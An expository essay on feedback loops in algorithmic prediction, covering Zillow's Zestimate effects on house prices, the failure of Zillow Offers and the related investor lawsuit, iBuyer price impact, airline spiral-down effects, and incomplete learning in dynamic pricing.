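PR(θ) = R(φ, θ) + [R(θ, θ) − R(φ, θ)]

A firm that only learns uses the records it has to make the first part small. A firm that steers also takes into account the part in brackets, which is the change in error that comes from people responding to the new model. Hardt and colleagues prove that steering can lower the performative risk by at most 4LP compared with learning, where L limits how fast the loss changes as the data change. A firm with little power therefore gains little from steering, much as a small farmer gains little from trying to influence the price of wheat.

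Competition reduces this power, at least in theory. In a model where people alter their data to win a firm's approval, Hardt and colleagues find that two firms offering identical services can each have no performative power, because people go to whichever is less demanding. In a market split evenly between many firms with the same aim, each firm has little influence, and the firms settle near a performatively stable model. If they colluded, they would together have a monopolist's power and would choose the performatively optimal model.

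Hardt and colleagues take their only empirical measurement from a study of search advertising by Sridhar Narayanan and Kirthi Kalyanam. Adverts with almost equal scores can end up in different positions on the page, so comparing them isolates the effect of position. Moving an advert from the second slot to the first raised clicks per showing by 0.0048 from a base of about 0.023, an increase of 21 per cent. Counting each search as a separate person gives P ≥ 0.0048. A search engine can do much more than swap two adverts, so P is probably far higher than this bound.

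Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) later ran their own experiment on search results, described in *An engine not a camera*. It tested how much a search engine can direct traffic by arranging its results, an ability central to the European Commission's Google Shopping case. The researchers could not change Google's algorithm, so they wrote a browser extension called Powermeter, which randomly rearranged the results on users' screens as they searched as usual on Google or Bing. The differences in clicks between arrangements gave a lower bound on each search engine's performative power, without any cooperation from Google or Microsoft.

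### How Zillow's estimates affect asking prices and sale prices

House sales have a stronger feedback loop than web searches, because each sale becomes evidence about the next house. Fu, Jin and Liu (2023), in *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead To Error Propagation?*, measured both directions of this loop for Zillow's Zestimate. The Zestimate is an automated valuation model, a statistical model that estimates a home's value from the prices of comparable homes that recently sold or are on sale, much as an estate agent would.

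Fu and colleagues copied the Zillow pages of about 800,000 homes in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh roughly every two weeks from March 2019 to March 2021. Their main sample contains 38,491 homes that went on sale. They needed their own copies because Zillow recalculates the past estimates in a home's graph with its latest algorithm, so the graph can differ a lot from what buyers and sellers saw at the time. They inferred that Zillow had changed the algorithm in April and October 2019, because in each of those months the past estimates for most homes changed at once. Zillow announced another update in June 2019.

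These three updates are the natural experiment. Fu and colleagues worked out how each update changed the effect of a home's recorded features, such as its floor area or type of roof, on its estimate. They then used only the differences in estimates caused by those changes. This method works only if buyers and sellers did not make the same changes, at the same time, in how they valued those features.

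Among homes listed throughout 2019, a 1 per cent higher Zillow estimate before listing raised the asking price by 0.733 per cent on average. When Fu and colleagues kept only listings within about a month of an update, where their assumption is most believable, the effect fell to 0.579 per cent. The plain correlation for 2019 was 0.639, lower than the main causal estimate of 0.733. They suggest this is because some owners renovate before selling, which raises the asking price before Zillow's estimate reflects the work.

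Buyers respond as well, though the evidence is weaker. Among homes with the same asking price, a 1 per cent higher estimate after listing raised the sale price by 0.081 per cent. The result comes from only 1,059 sales in Boston and Pittsburgh, because Texas does not require sellers to disclose sale prices. The standard error implies a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.005 to 0.157 per cent. Excluding the June update reduces the effect to 0.054 per cent, which could easily be zero. A higher estimate had no clear effect on whether a home sold.

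Zillow acknowledges that prices also feed back into its estimates. In Pittsburgh the average estimate was $223,000 just before listing and $249,000 just after, while the average asking price was $253,000. Fu and colleagues compared pages copied the day before a listing with pages copied the day after, to check whether Zillow and the sellers were both reacting to the same news. The estimates followed asking prices slightly more closely the day after.

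An earlier version of the study, *Human-Algorithm Interactions* (Fu, Jin and Liu, 2022), used a different instrument. Zillow sometimes bases an estimate partly on homes in other neighbourhoods, and shows some of them on the page only briefly. A seller is unlikely to know about these homes, so the researchers assumed that the homes' estimates could affect the asking price only through the Zestimate for the seller's own home.

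| | 2022 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Distant, rarely shown comparable homes | Algorithm updates in 2019 |
| Asking price, per 1% on the estimate | 0.66% | 0.733% |
| Sale price, per 1% on the estimate, given the asking price | 0.26% | 0.081% |
| Sales behind the sale-price figure | 11,982 | 1,059 |
| Areas compared in the Covid test | Neighbourhoods | Zip codes |

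The newer design, which uses an abrupt change in Zillow's algorithm, is more convincing than the one that uses distant homes. Zillow picks distant homes because they resemble the one for sale, so if large Victorian houses come into fashion across a city, their estimates and the seller's asking price will rise together even if the seller never looks at Zillow. A shift in taste like this is less likely to explain price changes that coincide with an abrupt change in the algorithm. But the newer design leaves far fewer sales to study, so the uncertainty about the effect on sale prices is large.

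The 2022 version also compared homes whose estimate was just above the asking price with homes whose estimate was just below it. The first group found buyers roughly a sixth faster, with no clear difference in sale price.

Yu (2020), in *Algorithmic Outputs as Information Source*, also found that estimates move sale prices. Among 120,482 homes sold in the Philadelphia area between May 2017 and May 2019, sale prices responded to changes in the Zestimate that had nothing to do with the home. People relied on the Zestimate more when their private information made it harder to agree on a price. Fu and colleagues (2022) similarly found that asking prices followed the Zestimate more closely in Austin, where sale prices are often secret, and in neighbourhoods where the houses differ a lot. They caution that earlier work on the Zestimate relied largely on Zillow's recalculated history instead of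 the figures people saw at the time.

These findings do not show that Zillow's estimates do harm. Yu suggests that the estimates may reduce racial disparities in prices by giving buyers and sellers less biased information. The Zestimate tends to be more accurate in rich neighbourhoods than in poor ones, which is the concern behind *Unequal Impact of Zestimate on the Housing Market*. Miller's account of that study for Carnegie Mellon University, *Machine Learning Algorithm That Prices Properties' Value Benefitted Market*, reports that the estimate nevertheless benefited the Pittsburgh market overall and reduced socioeconomic inequality in housing there.

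### Following one error

Suppose a house would be listed at $400,000, but its Zestimate is 5 per cent too high, at $420,000. With an effect of 0.733, the owner asks 3.665 per cent more, or $14,660. Suppose also that the house next door is not yet for sale, and that its estimate is an equally weighted average of ten comparable homes, including the overpriced one. That estimate then rises by $1,466. The equal weights are an assumption, since Zillow does not publish its formula and may use hundreds of homes. If the owner next door then sells, the asking price is about $1,075 too high, which adds about $107 to the estimate of a third house that has the second among its own ten.

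The error shrinks at each step, mostly because of the averaging but also because owners don't pass on all of it. It also spreads, because a home on the market could serve as a comparable for as many as 150 others, according to the 2022 version. If it had a weight of one tenth in each of their estimates, the false $14,660 would add $1,466 to each estimate, though only the few owners who sell soon would pass any of that on.

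Averaging does not reduce an error that all the comparable homes share. If all ten had estimates 5 per cent too high and all ten went on sale, the neighbour's estimate would rise by the full $14,660. An algorithm update that overvalues a whole type of house could cause such an error.

The Zestimate's full effect on the sale price is larger than 0.081, because that figure compares homes with the same asking price and so leaves out the estimate's effect on the asking price. In the same analysis, homes with a 1 per cent higher asking price sold for 0.939 per cent more. If that relation is causal, which the study did not test, the extra $14,660 on the asking price adds about $13,800 to the sale price. If the Zestimate is still 5 per cent too high after listing, its direct effect on buyers adds another $1,600. The two effects total about $15,400, or 77 per cent of the original $20,000 error.

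The same rough calculation with the 2022 figures gives 76 per cent. The two versions differ on whether the estimate works mainly through sellers or partly through buyers as well, but their totals are almost the same. They imply a feedback gain (the share of a forecast error that reappears in the next market price) of roughly three-quarters for an error that all the comparable homes share. That is high, but below one, the level at which errors stop shrinking.

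### Whether the errors last

Fu and colleagues first tested this in a simulation of 10,000 similar homes. Each home would start with an asking price of 102 and sell for 100 without a Zestimate. A few homes went on sale each week. Asking prices and sale prices responded to the estimates as in the real data, and new estimates for homes not on the market were averages of the latest prices. After 20 undisturbed weeks, the researchers raised the estimates by 20 per cent on average. Asking prices and sale prices jumped, then returned to normal after about 60 weeks. When the researchers instead applied a one-off disturbance to sale prices, its effect disappeared after about 20 weeks.

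They attribute the recovery to the averaging and to every effect in the chain being below one. But the simulation overstates the speed of the recovery, because its sale prices respond to the Zestimate only through the 0.081 effect, and a higher asking price does not directly raise the sale price. Including that link would slow the recovery but not prevent it. With a gain of 0.77, an error falls below a tenth of its original size after nine rounds.

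Zillow also has some safeguards. It is more likely to hide an estimate that is far from the asking price, and asking prices recovered sooner when Fu and colleagues added a similar rule to the simulation. The real algorithm also uses more than one week of prices, which weakens the effect of any single bad week but means that old errors take longer to drop out.

The Covid-19 pandemic allowed a test on real prices. Homes already on the market when the US government declared a national emergency on 13 March 2020 had asking prices set before the shock, so their sale prices relative to those asking prices showed how buyers in each zip code had reacted. Fu and colleagues removed the part of this measure explained by the features of the homes and the area, and subtracted the same measure for 2019. They compared later listings in zip codes where the remainder was positive with later listings in zip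 codes where it was negative. If the loop amplified errors, the gap between the two groups should have grown, or at least persisted.

| Month of listing, 2020 | Gap in estimate before listing | Gap in asking price | Gap in sale price |
|---|---|---|---|
| March–April | 5.6% | 1.6% | −1.5% |
| May–June | 4.8%* | 4.3%* | 4.7%* |
| July–August | 4.5% | 4.9%* | 2.7% |
| September–October | 2.1% | 2.7% | 1.7% |
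| November–December | 4.0% | 2.3% | −2.7% |

*Statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. Percentages are approximate.*

The gap in prices opened in early summer and faded by autumn, which counts against a self-reinforcing loop. The evidence from Zillow's estimates is less clear. Their gap was 4.0 per cent at the end of the year, hardly smaller than in July and August, although neither figure is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. Zillow had launched Zestimates nationwide in 2006, so there was no staggered adoption to study and no comparison group to show whether prices would have returned to normal sooner without the loop.

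The 2022 version also found no lasting divergence in prices, using a simpler comparison of neighbourhoods before and after the start of the pandemic. Two cautions from that version still apply. A later shock in the opposite direction could have cancelled the first, and small or gradual errors may not trigger the safeguards that a large error does.

The theoretical case for worrying about the loop predates these measurements. *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?* (Malik and Manzoor, 2023) starts from the idea that a displayed estimate anchors the sale price, which then becomes training data for the next estimate. Fu and colleagues write that a 2020 version of this work, by Malik alone, showed that such a loop may create a self-fulfilling prophecy. Their own results confirm that both links of the loop exist but suggest that it is too weak to sustain an error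 indefinitely.

A loop can hide errors even if it does not sustain them. With a gain of 0.77, overvaluing a house by $20,000 raises its sale price by about $15,400. The house then sells for only $4,600 less than Zillow's estimate, which makes the estimate look more than four times as accurate as it is. In March 2022 Zillow reported a median error of 6.9 per cent for homes off the market and 1.9 per cent for homes on it. Much of that difference probably comes from the asking price, which reflects what the seller knows about the house but also part of Zillow's own earlier estimate.

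## Buying houses by algorithm

Zillow also used its valuations to buy houses directly from their owners, through a business called Zillow Offers that ran from 2018 to 2021. In its last months, the business lost hundreds of millions of dollars on houses it had paid too much for. Zillow may have misled itself by pushing up the prices it was forecasting. Other possible explanations are that owners mainly accepted offers that were too high, that the market turned for unrelated reasons, or that managers overruled the algorithm.

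Zillow was one of several iBuyers, companies that buy houses quickly for cash, at prices set largely by algorithm, and resell them. An owner asks for an offer on the company's website. An automated valuation model estimates what the house would sell for, and the company makes an offer within hours. If the owner accepts, the company checks whether the house needs repairs, charges a fee and completes the purchase, often within weeks. It then makes light repairs and lists the house as any other seller would. Zillow planned to resell each house three to six months after its offer, so it needed to forecast the future price as well as estimate the present one.

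*Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2020) examines more than 6,000 iBuyer purchases and sales in five American markets, including Phoenix and Dallas, between 2013 and 2018. The iBuyers paid 3.6 per cent less than other buyers paid for similar houses in the same zip code and quarter, and resold for 1.6 per cent more than other sellers got. On a $250,000 house, that is a discount of $9,000 and a premium of $4,000. They also charged the owner a fee of 6.5 to 7.5 per cent, whereas estate agents usually take 6 per cent or less. Owners accepted the lower price and higher fee to sell quickly, since a listed house took 91 days to sell on average.

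An iBuyer must pay for repairs, interest, property tax, staff and the resale out of these earnings. The remaining profit is so small that a forecast a few per cent too high can wipe it out.

### The end of Zillow Offers

In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow bought 9,680 houses and sold only 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). On 2 November, Zillow Group (2021) announced that it would close its house-buying business and cut about a quarter of its workforce. It reduced the stated value of its houses by $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to get. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mainly on houses it had yet to take over.

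On Zillow's earnings call that day, the chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the forecasts (Zillow Group, 2021). Zillow had wanted to be a "market maker", earning a small margin on each trade, rather than a speculator on house prices. It had aimed to stay within two percentage points of breaking even on each house. Instead, its result swung from a gain of 5.76 per cent in the second quarter to an expected loss of 5 to 7 per cent in the fourth. Barton thought Zillow could fix its forecasts in most cities. But the business needed to be many times larger to make steady profits, and at that size a similar error could endanger the whole company.

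According to Zillow's finance chief, Allen Parker, house prices rose faster than the company's forecasts in the first half of the year, and it decided to buy more houses. In the second half, Parker said, prices kept rising but much more slowly, and Zillow found that it had agreed to buy houses for more than it could resell them for.

Zillow calculated the write-down by comparing each house's cost, including some spending beyond the purchase price, with its expected sale price minus selling costs. A house that Zillow had valued perfectly could therefore still add to the loss, so the write-down does not measure forecasting error alone.

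### Buying the houses it had overvalued

Because of the selection effect, an iBuyer can overpay even if its valuations are right on average. Suppose every house is worth $300,000 and the model's errors are spread evenly between 10 per cent too low and 10 per cent too high, so the offers run from $270,000 to $330,000. If owners know what their houses are worth and accept only offers above that, the company buys half the houses, at prices spread evenly between $300,000 and $330,000. It overpays by $15,000 on average. A test of the model on all the houses would find no bias, because it would include the ones whose owners refused.

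Lower offers reduce the overpayment but do not remove it. If the company takes $15,000 off every offer, only a quarter of the owners accept, and it still overpays them by $7,500 on average.

The business can work only because some owners will take less than full value for a quick sale. Suppose the company bids $24,000 below its estimates and owners will give up as much as $15,000 for speed. Then 35 per cent of them accept, and the company pays an average of $4,500 less than each house is worth. If ordinary sales become so fast that owners will no longer give up anything for speed, only 10 per cent accept, and the company overpays by an average of $3,000 per house.

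Buchak and colleagues found signs that iBuyers know about this danger. They used sales from 2006 to 2012, before iBuyers existed, to identify the kinds of house that a simple formula prices least accurately. iBuyers bought none of the hardest-to-price quarter of houses, even in cities where they were active. They preferred fairly new houses on modest plots, mostly costing between $100,000 and $250,000, and avoided houses that were unlikely to sell quickly. Among the houses they bought, they earned less on those that were harder to price.

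The same formula explained over 80 per cent of the variation in prices when an iBuyer was involved, and 68 per cent in other sales. Buchak and colleagues take this as evidence that iBuyers ignore things the owner knows about but an algorithm cannot easily record, such as a view or a neglected house next door. It may also reflect the iBuyers' choice of ordinary houses, which are easy to price by formula whoever the buyer is.

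To see how much information matters, Buchak and colleagues built a model of the housing market and fitted it to the data. When they removed the iBuyers' ability to tell good houses from bad ones, the iBuyers' share of sales fell from about 5 per cent to just over 1 per cent. In a very fast market, where houses typically sold in 30 days, their share fell almost to zero, and roughly 80 per cent of the houses they had judged to be good were not.

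In June 2021 the typical listing found a buyer in under 30 days in about 67 per cent of American metropolitan areas, compared with 5 per cent a year earlier. Buchak and colleagues argue that an iBuyer should have bought fewer houses in these conditions, but Zillow bought more. Only about 10 per cent of the serious sellers who asked Zillow for an offer accepted it, so the houses it bought could have differed greatly from those it made offers on.

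Adverse selection probably contributed to Zillow's loss, but it is hard to argue that it was the main cause. Zillow had made money in the second quarter, when houses were already selling very quickly. Its rivals also faced owners who had more information about their houses than any algorithm had.

### The slowdown of 2021

A slowdown in price growth can cause losses even if prices do not fall. Suppose a company values a house at $400,000 and bases its bid on prices rising by 6 per cent before it resells. If they rise by only 1 per cent, the house sells for $404,000, which is $20,000 less than the company expected.

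This outside change hurt the whole industry. Zillow's *Q3 2021 iBuyer Report* (2021) found that the median iBuyer resold a house for 1.8 per cent more than it had paid, down from 6.7 per cent in the previous quarter. In several metropolitan areas the typical iBuyer house sold at a loss.

Zillow's larger rival, Opendoor, shows how much of the damage was avoidable. It bought 15,181 houses in the same quarter, 79 per cent more than in the previous quarter, and sold 5,988 (Opendoor, 2021). Buchak and colleagues note that other iBuyers seem to have cut their purchases in late 2021, but Opendoor had not done so by the end of September.

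| | Zillow | Opendoor |
|---|---|---|
| Houses bought, third quarter of 2021 | 9,680 | 15,181 |
| Houses sold | 3,032 | 5,988 |
| Margin per house, second quarter | +5.76% | +10.8% |
| Margin per house, later in 2021 | −5% to −7% (fourth quarter, expected) | +7.5% (third quarter) |

*The companies define the margin differently. Both leave out general overheads.*

Opendoor's margin fell by 3.3 percentage points, while Zillow's was heading for a fall of 11 to 13 points. If Opendoor's experience shows roughly what the slowdown cost an iBuyer, the slowdown accounts for between a quarter and a third of Zillow's swing. The comparison is rough because the two companies did not buy the same houses, and Opendoor's figure covers houses it sold in the third quarter, many of which it must have bought before growth slowed. Still, Opendoor bought a great many houses in the same overheated market without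 announcing losses close to Zillow's.

### Offers above the algorithm's price

Investors who sued Zillow explain the difference between the two companies by saying that Zillow's managers, not its algorithm, set the final prices. *Brief in Opposition* (Melanson, Kathrein and colleagues, 2026), filed on the investors' behalf, says that Zillow began a secret programme called Project Ketchup in March 2021 to catch up with its competitors, and that managers added as much as 7 per cent to the algorithm's offers. Purchases more than doubled in one quarter, and Zillow told investors that better pricing models were responsible. The investors also say that Zillow cut the work it gave to contractors and the rates it paid them. Many contractors then turned Zillow down, and unrepaired houses piled up.

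Raising offers in this way makes the selection effect worse. In the example of the $300,000 houses, a 7 per cent increase adds $21,000 to every offer. The share of owners who accept rises from 50 to 85 per cent, and the average overpayment rises from $15,000 to $25,500. The company buys 70 per cent more houses, but its total overpayment nearly triples.

The investors' account is compatible with Parker's. If the forecasts lagged behind prices in the spring, adding a few per cent to them by hand could have been a reasonable correction. If nobody removed it when price growth slowed, it would have become an expensive mistake.

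No court has decided whether this is what happened. In August 2024 a federal judge in Seattle allowed the investors to sue as a group. His order's account of Project Ketchup comes from the investors' complaint, and he found only that Zillow had failed to show that its statements had no effect on its share price. The judge also observed that Zillow had reportedly overpaid by 5 to 7 per cent on average, about the size of the additions. This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because managers allegedly added at most 7 per cent, and selection and the slowdown would have caused some overpayment anyway.

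In *Jeremy Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the judge's order and held that Zillow's announcements in the autumn of 2021 had revealed new information about the extent of its pricing problems. Zillow had argued, among other things, that it did not disclose the manual additions until 9 and 17 November, after the period covered by the lawsuit. In making that argument, Zillow took for granted that there were manual additions, but did not concede their size or cost.

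On 5 October 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear Zillow's appeal in *Zillow Group, Inc., et al., Petitioners v. Jeremy Jaeger* (2026), without ruling on who was right. About three weeks later Zillow agreed to settle. Bishop (2026), in *Zillow agrees to pay $212.5M to settle investor lawsuit over failed home-flipping*, reports that the deal still needed a court's approval. If it goes through, there will be no trial to establish what the additions did. Despite a better quarter in 2021, Opendoor faced similar claims from investors about its own pricing algorithm, and had earlier agreed to pay $39 million to settle them.

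### What iBuyers did to house prices

None of these explanations depends on Zillow having moved the market. Zillow would have done so only if its purchases had a price impact, meaning a change in the market price caused by an investor's own buying or selling. Several studies have looked for a price impact from iBuyers or similar investors as a group.

Chen, Nie and colleagues (2023), in *Dance with Algorithms*, compared places that iBuyers entered at different times, using millions of transactions recorded by Zillow. They found that iBuyers raised local house prices by 4.1 per cent. This estimate is open to serious doubt because iBuyers chose their markets carefully, and prices in those markets might have moved differently from prices elsewhere even without them.

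Buchak and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by predicting each zip code's iBuyer share from the kinds of house that sold there between 2011 and 2014, before iBuyers became important. They then followed repeat sales of the same houses, leaving out sales that involved an iBuyer. Each extra percentage point of iBuyer share raised prices by 1.4 per cent, with a standard error of 0.27. The method fails if newer, mid-priced houses, the kind iBuyers like, were becoming more popular anyway.

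Their model of the housing market predicts a much smaller effect. In the model, prices rise by 0.8 per cent when iBuyers take 4.88 per cent of sales, which is about 0.16 per cent for each point of share. The measured effect of 1.4 per cent is more than eight times as large, so either the model leaves out most of the effect or the measurement picks up something else. The paper miscalculates the model's prediction as 1.6 per cent for each point and takes its closeness to the measured effect as support for the model.

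The two studies also differ on how quickly houses sell. Buchak and colleagues found that more listings sold within two weeks where iBuyers had a larger share, while Chen and colleagues found that the median time on the market rose by about 2.7 days.

Lindsey Raymond's *The Market Effects of Algorithms* (2025) looks more generally at investors who value houses by algorithm. It examines what happened when housing records moved from paper to digital, which made such valuations much cheaper. Algorithmic investors entered the market and bought mainly from minority owners, and the prices of minority-owned homes rose by 5 per cent. Raymond suggests that human buyers may have been undervaluing these homes.

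A higher price is therefore not always an error. In Raymond's study, it may correct an existing pricing error. In Buchak and colleagues' model, houses become more valuable because they are easier to sell. When an iBuyer's own buying raises prices, the increase costs it money only if prices fall back before it sells, since otherwise it resells at the higher price too.

### How much of the loss Zillow caused by moving prices

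Zillow could have moved the house prices it was predicting. In the third quarter, it bought 6,648 more houses than it sold. It then stopped buying, and Bloomberg reported that it planned to sell about 7,000 houses to investors for $2.8 billion, or about $400,000 each.

Zillow bought 9,680 houses in the third quarter of 2021, only about 0.7 per cent of all American home sales. The four largest iBuyers together bought 27,244, or 1.9 per cent, according to Zillow's *Q3 2021 iBuyer Report*. But iBuyers concentrated on a few cities, led by Phoenix, Atlanta and Dallas–Fort Worth. In Phoenix they already had about 6 per cent of sales in 2018. Within these cities, Zillow's share would have been higher still in the neighbourhoods it favoured.

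Zillow's purchases could also have distorted its valuations by entering the sales records its model learned from. If Zillow was the buyer in one in twenty of those sales and overpaid by 8 per cent each time, the average recorded price would be 0.4 per cent too high, or $1,600 on a $400,000 house. Published Zestimates could add to the distortion, but they influenced prices whether or not Zillow was buying.

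The expected losses of $544 million to $569 million covered almost 18,000 houses, by the investors' count, or roughly $31,000 each. A rough calculation shows how much of this loss Zillow's buying could explain. It attributes 36 per cent of the iBuyers' total effect on prices to Zillow, in line with its share of their purchases, and assumes that Zillow's part of the effect disappeared completely before it resold the houses.

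| Source of the estimate | Effect of all iBuyers | Zillow's part | On a $400,000 house | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buchak and colleagues, model | 0.8% | 0.3% | $1,100 | 4% |
| Chen and colleagues | 4.1% | 1.5% | $5,800 | 19% |
| Buchak and colleagues, measured effect at a 4.88% share | 6.8% | 2.4% | $9,700 | 31% |

The assumption that the effect disappeared is generous, because Opendoor and others were still buying and some of the price rise may have been permanent. But the studies describe average places, and Zillow may have moved prices more in neighbourhoods where it bought heavily and then sold in a hurry. A direct test would compare those neighbourhoods with similar ones nearby, before and after Zillow stopped buying.

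On these figures, Zillow's own influence on prices probably accounts for less than a fifth of its loss, and at most about a third unless its purchases were unusually concentrated. The rest came from overpaying for houses in a market where Zillow had little effect on prices.

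## A single seller that learns from its own prices

An airline or online shop that forecasts its own sales influences what it forecasts much more than Zillow did, because its prices largely determine how much it sells. Many such firms use dynamic pricing, in which software keeps changing prices in response to sales, remaining stock and the time left to sell it.

The software needs the firm's demand curve. *The Power of Two Choices in Dynamic Pricing* (2026) defines this as D(p), the probability that a customer buys at price p. Average revenue per customer is then p × D(p), and if extra units cost nothing to supply, the best price is the one that maximizes this. But a sale at $10 shows only that the customer was willing to pay at least $10, so a shop that has always charged $10 cannot tell what its sales would be at $15.

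Sales records can miss demand even at the price the firm charges, because they leave out lost sales, the purchases customers would have made if the product had not run out. Suppose a baker's customers want 15 loaves on half of all days and 25 on the other half. If the baker makes 20 loaves a day, average sales are 17.5. If the baker mistakes that for average demand and bakes less, average sales fall again, and output sinks towards 15. *Censored Data Forecasting* (2024) finds the same decline in simulated stock levels, but calls the full decline unrealistic because any stock manager would overrule the forecasts. The usual correction is to treat a sold-out day as evidence that demand was at least as high as the stock.

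### The spiral-down effect

Airlines sell similar seats at different fares, and have to decide how many to hold back for people who will pay the full fare. The standard method is Littlewood's rule, which *Hierarchical Empirical-Bayes Forecasting of Sparse Counts with Exposure* (2026) derives one seat at a time. Suppose the airline is deciding whether to protect a 40th seat. If it releases the seat, it earns the cheap fare. If it protects the seat, it earns the full fare, but only if at least 40 full-fare customers turn up. It should therefore protect seat number y as long as

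P(full-fare demand ≥ y) ≥ cheap fare / full fare

If the cheap fare is half the full fare, the airline protects seats for full-fare passengers until the chance of filling the next one drops below 50 per cent. With a bell-shaped forecast, it protects as many seats as the average number of full-fare passengers forecast. If the cheap fare is three-quarters of the full fare and the forecast has a standard deviation of 10 seats, the airline protects about 7 fewer, using the formula in *Identifying and Responding to Outlier Demand in Revenue Management* (2019).

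Littlewood's rule assumes that full-fare demand does not depend on how many cheap seats are on sale. Suppose this is false for a weekly flight with 100 seats, a full fare of $400 and a cheap fare of $200. Sixty flexible travellers book first, and they take cheap seats while there are any and otherwise pay full fare. Thirty business travellers then buy only full-fare tickets. The software starts with a forecast of 80 full-fare customers, then uses each flight's full-fare sales as the forecast for the next.

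| Flight | Seats protected | Cheap tickets sold | Full-fare tickets sold | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 20 | 70 | $32,000 |
| 2 | 70 | 30 | 60 | $30,000 |
| 3 | 60 | 40 | 50 | $28,000 |
| 4 | 50 | 50 | 40 | $26,000 |
| 5 | 40 | 60 | 30 | $24,000 |
| 6 | 30 | 60 | 30 | $24,000 |

On the second flight, the airline releases ten more cheap seats, and ten flexible travellers who would have paid $400 pay $200. The software records ten fewer full-fare sales and releases another ten cheap seats for the third flight. The decline stops when the forecast reaches 30. That forecast is performatively stable because it comes true every week. With no cheap seats, the airline would have earned $36,000 per flight.

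Correcting for lost sales would not help this airline, because every flight leaves with ten empty seats and nobody is turned away. Averaging all past flights would only slow the decline. The airline would still end up protecting just 40 seats, but after about 30 flights instead of four.

*Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2006) analyses this process mathematically. An earlier conference version (Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello, 2004) includes an example with random demand, in which about 50 bargain hunters, 50 flexible travellers and 50 full-fare customers want seats on a plane that holds 100. The cheap fare is 70 per cent of the full fare. The best policy is to reserve 95 seats for full-fare sales. A manager who wrongly believes that there are only two separate groups of 75 would reserve 70. Sticking with 70 would still be better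 than repeatedly updating the number from recorded full-fare sales. Those updates drive it down to the worst possible level, as they did in all ten simulated runs shown.

This evidence comes from theory and simulation, and does not show how much money airlines have lost. Kleywegt and colleagues say some practitioners already knew of the effect. *Revenue Optimization with Price-Sensitive and Interdependent Demand* (2025) still lists it as a weakness of the classical models, and proposes models in which demand for one fare depends on the other fares on offer.

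### Incomplete learning

The airline's software is wrong about how customers behave. A seller whose assumptions are correct can also get stuck if it always charges the price that currently looks best. Suppose a coffee roaster's average weekly sales are 120 − 4p bags at a price of p dollars. The best price is $15, which sells 60 bags and brings in $900. The roaster knows that demand follows a straight line, but doesn't know the numbers 120 and 4.

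The roaster tries $9 one week and $11 the next. On average it would sell 84 and 76 bags at these prices, but by chance it sells 88 and 72. The line through these two results is 160 − 8p, which makes $10 look like the best price. This line and the true one both predict sales of 80 bags at $10. The roaster charges $10, sells about 80 bags a week and finds its forecasts accurate.

At $15, the true line gives 60 bags and the roaster's gives 40. The roaster would take in $900 a week at that price, $100 more than it does at $10, but it expects only $600 and so has no reason to try it. More weeks at $10 won't correct the mistake, because the sales data from those weeks fit any line that passes through 80 bags at $10.

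A seller that learns from its own prices can stay at a poor price for ever, a problem called incomplete learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces the idea to the economist Michael Rothschild, who showed in 1974 that this can happen to a short-sighted seller. *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) studies a seller that knows one of two demand curves is correct, but not which. If the seller always charges the price that currently looks best, it may end up at the right price or at the price where the two curves cross. Both curves predict the same demand at the crossing price, so sales there don't help the seller learn which curve is correct.

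Real sales vary from week to week, so the roaster's estimate of the best price would move around a little, but these movements may never reveal the true line. *Simultaneously Learning and Optimizing Using Controlled Variance Pricing* (den Boer and Zwart, 2014) proved that, with straight-line demand and normally distributed noise, there is some chance that the price never approaches the best one. The proof covers only prices that stick at the highest level the seller allows. This may be very unlikely, and a manager could fix it by raising the limit. But the paper's simulations suggest that prices can also settle between the limits, and that they almost never settle on exactly the right one.

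### What price experiments cost

The remedy is to vary prices on purpose, by smaller amounts as evidence builds up. *Dynamic Pricing with an Unknown Demand Model* (Keskin and Zeevi, 2014) gives a method in which the price in period t must differ from the average of all past prices by at least κ/t^¼, where the seller chooses κ. If the price that currently looks best is closer than that, the seller moves it further away. Den Boer and Zwart similarly forbid prices within a slowly shrinking "taboo interval" around the past average.

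With κ set at $2, the coffee roaster would have to stay at least $1 from its average price in week 16 and 63 cents from it in week 100. Small deviations are cheap, because revenue is nearly flat around the best price. Charging $14 or $16 instead of $15 costs the roaster $4 a week. If its average price were already close to $15, these deviations would cost about $300 over 100 weeks, while staying at $10 for that long would cost $10,000. (The $300 leaves out whatever the roaster lost before it found the right price.)

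Researchers measure the cost of learning as regret, the total revenue a seller loses compared with one who knew the demand curve from the start. A seller stuck at a wrong price loses a constant amount per period, so its regret grows in proportion to the number of periods, T. Keskin and Zeevi proved that no method can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than √T, and that their own method comes close to this limit. In a similar problem that the *Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes, a seller with 10,000 customers loses roughly the revenue from 100 of them. When Keskin and Zeevi simulated sellers who varied their prices too much or too little, regret grew faster, at rates between T^0.64 and T^0.80.

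A seller that has charged one price for years has an advantage, because it knows demand at that price almost exactly and can learn the slope of demand by charging any other price. If the old price isn't already the best one, the smallest achievable regret then grows only as fast as the logarithm of T. But pricing managers usually did not experiment, according to a 2003 Boston Consulting Group report cited by Keskin and Zeevi.

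### Drivers who trigger surge pricing

These methods assume that people respond to the price but not to the rule behind it. Shoppers who know that a shop marks down its unsold coats every January may wait until then, and the shop will record weak demand in December. This is a strategic response, and sellers' own workers can respond strategically too.

When the ride-hailing company Uber has too few drivers for the number of customers, it adds a surge fee to its fares, which is meant to attract more drivers. At Reagan National Airport near Washington, D.C., drivers created shortages by switching off their apps together, then switched them back on to collect the higher fares. *Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility* (Schröder, Storch and colleagues, 2020) compared fares there with the passenger capacity of arriving planes. In the evenings, the surge fee repeatedly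 jumped and fell back with no apparent connection to the number of passengers landing.

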